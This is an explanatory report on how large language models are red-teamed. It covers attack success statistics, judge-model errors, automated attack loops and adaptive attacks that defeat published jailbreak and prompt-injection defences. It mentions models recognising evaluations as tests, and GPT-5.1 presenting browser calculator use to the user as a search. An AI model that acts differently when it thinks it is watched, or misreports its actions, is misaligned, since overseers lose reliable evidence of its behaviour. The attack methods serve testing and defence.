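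### What happens when only the instructions change

In a 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker and its method the same and changed only the instructions, to see how this affected the attacks' success rate.

The researchers began with five sets of instructions for human testers, written by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three areas of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most detailed also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

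The same language model then played the attacker, writing 100 prompts for each set and improving them with a standard program. The researchers sent all the prompts to five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Some replies were unusable, so the results come from 20,812 attacks.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
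|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to autonomy, probably because the models have strong safeguards against requests such as the one about ricin, or because a narrow target leaves the attacker fewer things to try. For psychological harm, however, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. Short instructions did better than long ones once the researchers had allowed for differences between the target models, the areas of harm and the original texts.

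Definitions of harm are associated with fewer successes, which seems odd because knowing what counts as harmful should help a tester find it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition marks the limits of a concept and may trigger a refusal. A definition of psychological harm, for instance, contains the kind of language that safety training teaches a model to handle cautiously, and an attacker that has just read it may repeat that language in its prompts.

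Nobody has tested this explanation, and the effect is the least certain of the four (p = 0.042, just under the usual limit of 0.05). The researchers also did not compare instructions that were identical except for the definitions. Each of the five original instructions had definitions either in all its versions or in none. The averages imply that about two of the five had them, and those may differ from the rest in many other ways. The result for worked examples has the same weakness, although the difference is larger.

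Even if the effect is real, it doesn't justify leaving definitions out. A high success rate shows that attacks were easy, but they may not have revealed anything important. Definitions may keep testers working on the harms the exercise is supposed to examine, even when those harms are harder to produce.

Changing the area of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, while switching to a different target model changed them by about 1.31. An attack that works 17% of the time would rise to about 20% in the first case and 21% in the second. These changes are modest, and the four features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, but they are large enough to mislead. A company that tested its old model with worked examples and its new model without them might report a big improvement in safety that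 came only from the change in instructions.

The attackers were AI models, not people. Language models are known to react to small changes in wording, so Feffer and colleagues regard it as almost inevitable that instructions would have some effect. They repeated the experiment with a more capable commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target, and found the same patterns, which makes the result more convincing for automated tests. But a person might skim a long set of instructions, ignore a definition or take an example as a hint to try something else. The researchers say that such simulations cannot replace studies of human testers.

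### Can anyone repeat the results?

Reproducing a red-teaming result can mean repeating a failure or repeating an exercise, and the claim that results cannot be reproduced fails to distinguish the two. Suppose the fraud investigator finds a message that makes the furniture chatbot refund a sofa. The message may not work every time, but she can send it 100 times and report that it worked 12 times. Anyone with access to the same version of the chatbot can then check her figure.

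According to CSET (2024), the organisers of the 2024 red-teaming event at DEF CON required participants to prove that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output. The year before, participants could submit a single shocking answer. So individual failures are reproducible in principle, provided that the tester records the prompt and the developer keeps the old version of the chatbot available.

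Counting the failures is harder because the judge can vary as well. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used a language model to score replies and found that it sometimes gave different scores for the same prompt. Others struggled to score replies that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer. It is also unclear whether an invented, useless bomb recipe should count as a failure because the model did not refuse, or as harmless because nobody could use it. Two teams could therefore report different success rates even if they ran the same prompts and got the same replies.

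Outsiders can seldom repeat a whole exercise with a similar team, the same instructions and the same amount of time to see whether it finds the same faults. In the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, only three of the six exercises had specific examples of harmful behaviour published. Anthropic went furthest, releasing 38,961 attacks by its crowdworkers. Other researchers can rerun those attacks on a new model, but they cannot learn from this what a different group of crowdworkers would have thought of. Outside researchers can also lose access to the models. One interviewee's laboratory was cut off from OpenAI's models because its red teaming broke the terms of use.

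A careful tester can make a single failure repeatable, so it is too strong to say that red-teaming results cannot be reproduced. Hardly anyone has been able to investigate whether a second team would form the same overall picture of a product.

### The case for human judgement

Microsoft has a good reply to the demand for fixed procedures. In its paper on testing 100 products, it argues that people are essential for recognising new kinds of harm, understanding how an answer will come across in another culture, and sensing how it may affect a person's feelings. On this view, the dependence on individual testers is partly a strength, because a procedure that gave the same result whoever carried it out would have to leave out whatever only some people can see.

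The influence of testers and their instructions is clearest with new harms, because a checklist can contain only what its writers have thought of. Microsoft's list of known failures did not work on GPT-4.

Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues illustrate the cultural problem. One researcher asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight. The English response was that he would certainly ruin his eyes, followed by a sarcastic remark about going blind early. The Chinese response was that he shouldn't worry and could use his phone as much as he liked. Both answers were bad, one too alarming and the other too reassuring, and a tester who read only one language would have reported only one of them. Another researcher was not sure how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

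One of the developers in *Organization Matters* worked on a therapy app with advice from psychologists, whose questionnaires were sound in themselves. But people who got the questions from a chatbot were often confused or annoyed, and long questions could make them anxious, so the team shortened them. No checklist would have predicted this, and the experts didn't either. The team learned it from users. The example supports using human judgement to test for emotional effects, but it doesn't support relying only on a company's own testers.

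Testers may also lack the experts they need. One of Alvarado Garcia's 22 interviewees wanted professionals to assess recipes for poison gas, but none of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on their red teaming.

The weakness in Microsoft's position is that judgement is hard to check. If only an experienced tester can tell that an answer is harmful, outsiders and the manager deciding whether to delay a product have to take her word for it. Testers also disagree. An organisation that relies on their judgement should therefore make it easier to check, for example by having two people assess difficult answers separately and publishing how often they differed.

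### What a standard procedure could fix

A procedure can standardise how testers describe their work without dictating what they try, as the question bank in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues does. Before an exercise, the organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, what kind of failure they are looking for and how much risk they would accept. During it, they should record who is on the team, what its blind spots may be, and what instructions, time and tools it has. Afterwards, they should report the cost and the findings, and name the person responsible for each repair.

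Companies might accept such guidance. When NIST asked for public comments on red teaming, even experienced firms wanted more concrete advice. The main objection is that publishing full instructions and successful attacks could help criminals, so Feffer and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper that a company which cannot publish its instructions should at least say how long they were, which harms they named, and whether they included examples or definitions.

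At the 2024 DEF CON event, everyone tested the same model with the same software. The organisers set the standard of proof and defined a flaw as behaviour that clearly departed from the developer's own description of the model. Participants chose what to attack, and a team of human judges assessed every report over the weekend. CSET considered this approach a step in the right direction.

Under this definition, however, a tester who finds a harm that the developer's description omits may have no flaw to report. Any fixed definition has this effect to some degree, so a company also needs a way to record findings that do not fit. In the furniture shop, the question about the bookcase might fit no category on the form and still be the most important one anyone asked.

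Some tests are easier to script than others. Microsoft's count of men and women in 50 generated images could become a routine check, run by any competent employee after every update. The conversation with a person in distress could not be made routine in this way, because a frightened person would react to what the chatbot had just written. A company can specify the tester's role, the length of the conversation and how to assess the replies, but the tester has to decide what to say next.

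A team could divide its time the same way, spending part of it on set tasks, which show whether the new version is better than the old one, and part on open exploration. For the exploration, the experiment on instructions suggests giving some testers a short brief and others a long one with examples, because a single set of instructions may steer everyone towards the same failures.

Some of the tests should also stay secret from the developers. *Organization Matters* warns that when the defending team sees the list of attack types in advance, it can strengthen the product against just those. The product would then do well on the standard test but remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

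## How much of a chatbot's behaviour testing can cover

A company can run thousands of tests on a chatbot, find nothing wrong, and still see it fail in public within a week of release. The fault may be too rare to have shown up in the tests, or it may arise only in conditions that nobody tested, such as a very long conversation. Running more tests of the same kind makes it more likely that the company will find a rare fault, but not one that depends on untested conditions.

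### The chance of missing a rare fault

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations. A randomly chosen test conversation misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that once in every 100,000 conversations, a chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. If the company runs 10,000 tests before release, the chance that none of them reveals the fault is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. If the chatbot then has a million conversations a day, about ten people a day will get the dangerous advice. The company would have had to run about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once before release.

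Some chatbot failures are so rare that a test of thousands of replies can miss them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports failure rates for ChatGPT, which they measured by having an AI model grade replies from real use. For GPT-5.4, the grader flagged 3.7 replies in every 100,000 for self-harm content, 110 for sexual content and 322 for made-up facts. At those rates, a random sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 32 flagged for made-up facts, but there is a 69% chance that it would contain none flagged for self-harm content. Even a very low failure rate, such as the one Google reported for the AI summaries in its search results, can mean many failures when enough people use the product.

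### What a clean result rules out

Usually a company doesn't know p. It knows that n tests found nothing, and wants to know how common an unseen fault could still be. The convention is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

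p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a chatbot's failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a chatbot that handles a million conversations a day could still fail in up to 300 of them.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a death cannot exclude a death rate of 5%.

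The figure of 300 failures a day is an upper bound, not a forecast. The chatbot may have no such fault, or it may fail ten times a day, as in the example. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who adopt the upper bound to be cautious can make mistakes when they base further predictions on it.

The rule also assumes that testers would notice any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report that there were none. In chatbot testing, thoroughness depends on the person or program reading the replies. If a judge model (an AI model that decides whether replies are harmful) spots only half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 600 failures a day.

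Williams and colleagues took this problem into account. They searched about 700,000 replies from real use of GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would put the bound at about 1 in 233,000 replies, but they claimed only that no new kind occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000. Their bound was more cautious because they assumed that their search was certain to notice a problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once. At that rate, a million replies a day could include nearly 30 failures of one undiscovered kind.

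It's possible to get more out of a small test than a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that each prompt has its own probability of producing a bad reply, even if the reply the tester happened to get was fine. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure over n prompts is

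1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to trigger a failure. The researchers measured this probability for each prompt in a small set, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to estimate the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

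A tenfold error is large, since it's the difference between ten failures a day and a hundred. But a company that only counted failures in the small test might have found none. For most of the experiments, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence, which is quicker than judging whole replies but less realistic. They also drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, whereas a company's customers may write different kinds of prompts from its testers.

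### Why the rule of three fails for red teaming

Red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so their prompts are not a random sample of what people ask. If 300 attacks out of 10,000 succeed, that doesn't mean 3% of customers will get a harmful answer. If none succeed, the company has good evidence that those attacks don't work. It still can't conclude that fewer than 3 in 10,000 ordinary conversations go wrong, because ordinary people will ask things that no attacker would bother to try.

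Red-team attacks are seldom independent. A team might write 10,000 prompts by rewording 20 ideas 500 times each. If the chatbot resists one version of an idea, it will probably resist many of the others, so the test may reveal little more than 20 independent attempts would.

OpenAI has some direct evidence that a chatbot's responses to difficult prompts are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. It keeps a set of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and reports in its system cards how new models respond to them. Williams and colleagues compared these results with the models' behaviour after release. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content in real use had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The test results correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of those cases, about as often as a coin toss would.

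From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, the share of unsafe replies to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use the rate for the same category fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Someone who saw only the test results would have thought the new model was worse. The prompts may still have revealed a real weakness, but one that ordinary users were less likely to encounter.

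OpenAI has since tried to get closer to a random sample. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the same 13 cases. Across all the predictions, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, though the worst errors were far larger.

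Thirteen cases is a small sample, and OpenAI was evaluating its own method. The comparison still supports the statistical argument because the replayed conversations, unlike the difficult prompts, came from ordinary use.

Replaying conversations may also help because models can often recognise conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 99–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real or replayed conversations. A model that behaves differently under test could pass 10,000 tests without showing how it will behave for customers. GPT-5.2 could tell the difference when asked, but the experiment doesn't show that it always acts on it.

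### Conditions that nobody tested

Jones and colleagues distinguish between risk due to the scale of a release and risk due to differences between testing and use. Running more of the same tests reduces only the first. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests in English and finds no failures, but 2% of its chatbot's million daily conversations are in Welsh and the rest are in English. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 294 failures a day in English, but no bound for the 20,000 conversations in Welsh. Doubling the number of English tests would lower the English bound to 147 without reducing the risk in Welsh.

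Most of the Welsh conversations will probably go well, but the company's tests give no evidence of this. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drugs, notes that the rule of three can be applied separately to subgroups such as older patients. A company could do the same with languages. If 200 of its 10,000 tests were in Welsh and none failed, it could say that the failure rate in Welsh was probably below 1.5%. It could make a much stronger claim about English, and an overall figure for all 10,000 tests would hide the difference.

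Long conversations are especially hard to cover. Even if a user had only three choices at each of ten turns, there would be 59,049 different conversations. Some problems build up slowly, as they did in long conversations with Microsoft's Bing Chat. CSET, which examined 23 tools and other resources for red teaming, notes that tools with a fixed list of prompts may be unable to test such exchanges, because each new message has to depend on the previous answer.

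Some chatbots store facts about a user and use them weeks later, which extends the problem across several conversations. A customer might tell the furniture shop's chatbot in March that she has a baby, then ask in June for a tall bookcase for the small bedroom. The chatbot should use what it stored about the baby and mention the wall bracket, but it might not. It might also repeat something she told it in confidence while her sister is reading over her shoulder. A tester with a new account would see neither problem, because the chatbot would have nothing to remember.

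Testers who think only about attackers can overlook benign users. In one of CSET's examples, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to someone without legal training, who may then be fined for using it in court. A test made up only of hidden instructions and jailbreaks would not include that person's question, so the team has to decide beforehand to test for this danger.

Other gaps appear when the product changes after the test. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between models. They couldn't separate changes in the product from changes in what people asked, but either could make an old test result misleading.

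Each feature that a user can switch on or off doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten such features have 1,024 combinations, so a budget of 10,000 tests allows fewer than ten for each. Some faults appear only when particular parts work together. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues say that replaying conversations would have revealed the fault before release. But they forecast that GPT-5.4 would do the same in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and later measured 35. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the real product.

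Even OpenAI's replayed conversations leave out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests that came through other companies' software. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a feature that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that red teaming remains necessary for rare but severe failures.

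### Depth or breadth

A red team with a fixed budget has to choose between examining a few risks closely and many briefly. *Red-teaming: Why it's both imperfect & essential*, an essay by a practising red teamer, gives an example from cybersecurity. A team could spend all its time testing whether a chatbot will help someone exploit an open redirect, a flaw that lets a link to a trusted website send visitors to a different one. It would understand that risk well but have no idea whether the chatbot would help build a fake banking page. If it divided its time among several kinds of attack, it would learn more about the range of dangers but might give up on each before finding a prompt that works.

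This choice can be quantified for random tests. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the failure rate if a company divides 10,000 tests equally and none of them fail.

| Conditions tested | Tests for each | Highest likely failure rate in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3% |

An upper bound of 3% on the failure rate may be good enough for questions about the colour of a sofa, but not for questions about an overdose. However, a company that runs all its tests under one condition won't notice if the chatbot fails every time under another.

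Common faults take few tests to find. If a chatbot gives bad answers in 10% of Welsh conversations, 30 Welsh test conversations have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. It therefore makes sense to test many conditions briefly, then focus most of the remaining testing where failures would do the most harm or where the first tests found something odd. Some of the companies in Feffer's survey used an early round of testing to decide where to look next.

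The arithmetic is less helpful for skilled attacks. A tester may need several days of attempts, each building on the last, to find a method that works, and ten testers who each spend an hour on different subjects might all fail. CSET therefore treats depth and breadth as design choices, along with the imagined attacker and the harm the team wants to prevent.

### What an attack success rate measures

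Companies and researchers often summarise a red-teaming exercise with an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a specified judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that people often compare rates that measure different things.

The biggest difference is the number of attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One team could therefore correctly publish a success rate of 1% and another a rate of 63% for the same attack on the same chatbot.

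Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a well-known study of jailbreaks (prompts or settings that get a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse). The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It generated 392 replies to each harmful request with its own method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one reply with the rival. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a new medicine by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one.

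They also tested repeated attempts without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, a judge model rated at least one reply harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judge models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of elaborate jailbreaks may come from trying again.

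An average over many requests can hide a further difference. The table compares two imaginary chatbots, each tested with 100 harmful requests.

| | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Success on all 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Practically 0% |
| One request always works and 99 never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The chatbots look equally safe after one attempt, but the first chatbot is far more vulnerable to a persistent attacker. In experiments reported in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The last column of the table follows *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts an attack as successful only if it works every time.

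The most useful figure depends on the danger. A criminal who wants instructions for a weapon can try a thousand times and needs only one good answer, so the middle column matters most. For an ordinary user who asks a question once, the risk is closer to the figure in the first column, although the prompts in a jailbreak test are probably nothing like hers.

Even if two teams make the same number of attempts, their prompts may not test what they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the same 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such prompts may only mean that the chatbot answers reasonable questions.

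The judge model's errors can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful reply to half of all attacks. The judge flags 76% of the first chatbot's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. It flags 90% of the second chatbot's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, so its measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks considerably worse, even though the judge is right 80% of the time for both. This could happen if one chatbot tends to refuse in an unusual way that the judge misclassifies.

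The critique draws its main examples from academic studies, several of them about older models, so it doesn't show that companies' published rates are wrong. It also accepts that red teaming can be valuable without producing a rate, because one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Its objection applies when a company uses a rate to claim that its new chatbot is safer than the last one or than a competitor's. The critique says a company making that claim should define exactly what it is measuring, check that its prompts are really harmful, and report how accurate the judge is for each chatbot. The company also needs to keep detailed records of individual attempts, because without them it is often impossible to correct the comparison later.

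## What automated testing adds and what it leaves to people

People typing messages themselves can test only a tiny part of what a chatbot might say, so companies use programs that write attacks, send them to the chatbot and score its replies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* explains that Microsoft's red team turned to automation because it had too many products and kinds of risk to examine by hand.

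### How an automated attack works

Suppose the furniture shop wants to know whether its chatbot will refund a sofa that nobody bought. An automated test runs in a loop:

1. A person states the goal, in this case a refund without a valid order.
2. An attacking model writes a message to the chatbot.
3. The chatbot replies.
4. A judge model scores the reply by how far it meets the goal.
5. The attacking model uses the reply and the score to write a better message.

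Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the score is high enough or the budget runs out.

An automated test's goal may not suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, where a score based on questions unrelated to banking would mislead the bank. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the attacking model's success rate also changed with the wording of its instructions.

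The attacking model may keep rewording an idea that will never work, and it tends to reuse what people have already tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's attacks, which included codes, foreign languages and various disguises.

An automated test may not run on the product customers will use. If the program sends prompts directly to the rented language model, it won't test the shop's refund tool. Replies also vary by chance, so Srivastava and colleagues advise running a test several times rather than relying on the success rate from one session.

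The judge may misread the reply. The shop doesn't need a judge for the sofa, because it can check its payment records. But if the goal is to get unsafe advice about a bookcase, someone or something has to decide whether the advice is unsafe.

A judge's mistakes do more damage when the attacking model learns from the judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives full marks whenever the chatbot writes "refund approved". The attacking model might get the chatbot to put those words in a poem, and the program would report a success even though no refund had been issued. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) followed several attacks through many rounds of revision, and human labellers did not consistently find the later replies more harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their attacks hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

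### What companies automate

Microsoft's open-source tool for this work is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. It contains sets of prompts, converters that change a prompt's form (by translating or encoding it, for instance), ready-made attack loops, and scorers for text and other media. A tester chooses the goal and combines the parts. The model that writes the attacks can be a version of a powerful model without the usual restrictions, which might otherwise make it refuse.

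The converters are useful because safeguards may work for one form of a request and not for another. In one Microsoft operation, a model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused typed illegal requests, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. Once a team knows about such a weakness, a program can test it with hundreds of other requests and repeat each one to estimate how often it works. The tester still has to choose methods that suit the model, since attacking a small model with codes would probably waste time if it can't read them.

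Microsoft says PyRIT moved its operations from fully manual probing to human testing with automated support. Microsoft warns against using the tool to replace people entirely.

OpenAI used a similar mix of people and programs to test GPT-6 Astra. *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes Anthropic describing red teaming as a qualitative method that can lead to automated, quantitative tests. On this view, people discover a kind of failure and a program then measures it.

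OpenAI also reran old jailbreaks on Astra, but *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, shows why that isn't enough by itself. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In simulated tasks, a standard attack never worked on an assistant running on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded in 75% of cases. The paper doesn't describe how the three companies test their own products before release.

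### How often judge models are wrong

Automatic judges handle plain refusals well, but they often disagree about replies that a person would count as successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 replies from two older Meta models to eight automatic judges, some of them language models and others simpler filters. All eight classed 918 replies as failed attacks and 10 as successful ones. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks.

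These disagreements can change a test's conclusion. For Llama 3, the annotator found a success rate of 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged many refusals just because they mentioned bombs or weapons, gave a rate of 7.7%. Another judge, a classifier that missed fake news and fake reviews, gave 1.9%. A company using the filter would have concluded that Llama 3 was less secure than Llama 2, and one using the classifier might have concluded the opposite, although the annotator found little difference.

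*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judge models do much worse on harder material. Its researchers attacked four open models, kept only the replies that one judge model had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, but it also says that more severe labels were rarer, which is consistent with this figure.) On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges averaged less than 60% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

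The title overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers kept only flagged replies and so removed most of the plain refusals, which judges get right. But red teamers care most about the replies that remain, and a judge can be nearly useless on those even if it scores well on a full set of replies.

Even a small error rate is a problem when a program makes thousands of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. A program that tries the same request 10,000 times will get about ten false alarms from a chatbot that gives only harmless replies, and if it stops at the first, it will record a successful attack. Something like this seems to have happened with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers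 corrected for the judge's mistakes. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request.

Using more judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four judges gave almost unanimous verdicts that differed from the human labels.

Automatic judges also miss harm. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 replies and found 26 subtle harms that the automatic judge had missed. The paper's other figures imply that this was about 13% of the harmful replies. The paper therefore describes its measured success rates as too low, whereas those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were too high. To correct for its judge's errors, a company needs people to check a sample from its own test.

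People make mistakes as well. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) mentions fatigue, personal bias and differences in expertise. One annotator produced all the human labels used by Wan and colleagues, who acknowledge that someone who can tell whether code works may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

### Judging medical and financial advice

Microsoft found judge models less reliable in specialised fields, and several studies from 2026 support this. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found judge models unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising open harm such as violence. Bad advice about a pension can sound exactly like good advice, whereas a violent reply usually contains violent words.

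Medical answers are hard for a model to judge partly because doctors themselves disagree about some of them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores between judge models and people of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Doctors agreed with one another little better on such questions, at 0.57 to 0.73, and where they disagree, even a better judge model has no shared expert view to match.

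Judge models may also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) concerns cases like the calf pain in Microsoft's example, where a good answer depends on a fact that the user left out. The stricter of the clinicians approved 52% of 50 answers. The four judge models each approved more, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Letting the judges vote, with ties counted as approval, didn't bring the result closer to the clinicians' view. Requiring all four to approve seemed to work better, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

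A high rate of agreement between a judge model and experts can be misleading. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judged whether a simulated counsellor's replies were harmful, and it agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of roughly 90 replies. The paper calls this strong alignment. But if 85 out of 100 replies are harmful, a judge that flags every reply will agree with the experts 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was only 0.33 to 0.39.

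### People against programs

Two studies that compared people and programs on the same targets seem to reach opposite conclusions. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a website run by their security company, Dreadnode. The users tried to solve puzzles such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Nasr and colleagues held a competition, with a top prize of $8,000, in which more than 500 participants used prompt injection against AI assistants. A search program attacked the same assistants.

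| | Mulla and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 30 puzzles | 29 combinations of task, model and defence |
| Success by people | 47.6% | 100% together, 75% for the best individual |
| Success with automation | 69.5% | 69% |
| Automated attempts | 472.5 per session on average | Up to 800 per target |

The automated results are almost the same across the studies, but the targets are too different for that similarity to mean much. The studies disagree mainly because they count people differently.

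Mulla and colleagues counted each user separately on each puzzle, and users chose their own methods. The few who wrote programs may have been more skilled, and they were certainly more persistent, since manual sessions averaged only eight attempts. The researchers also used the number of requests to separate the groups, initially labelling sessions with ten or fewer as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated. Anyone who used a program at any point counted as automated, even if most of the work was manual. The study therefore partly compares long efforts with short ones. People who succeeded by hand were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated successes, but people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

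Nasr and colleagues credited people with beating a target if any participant beat it. This favours a crowd, just as repeated attempts favour a single attacker. The program had only one run at each target, and the researchers think it would have benefited from several. Only three participants tried all 29 targets. One beat about two more targets than the program did, and the other two participants beat fewer than the program.

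A company that wants to know whether the public will break its chatbot should give more weight to the crowd's result, because the chatbot will also face a crowd. To decide between hiring another tester and buying more computing time, the company needs to know what each useful finding costs, which neither study shows.

In both studies, a computer could usually check whether an attack had worked, because the chatbot either revealed the secret or didn't. This largely avoids the problem of unreliable judges, but it also means neither study shows whether a program can replace a tester who has to recognise cruelty or bad medical advice.

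### Agents that run the whole test

An AI agent can also take over the work of setting up tests and reporting on them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a Dreadnode product that accepts a goal in ordinary language, chooses the attacks, writes and runs the code, and produces a report. In May 2026 the researchers reported a trial against Llama Scout, an older Meta model, in which the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours. They claim a success rate of about 85% and say such work previously took weeks.

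The developers reported this result for their own product. They did not time experts doing the same job by hand, and they acknowledge they haven't formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

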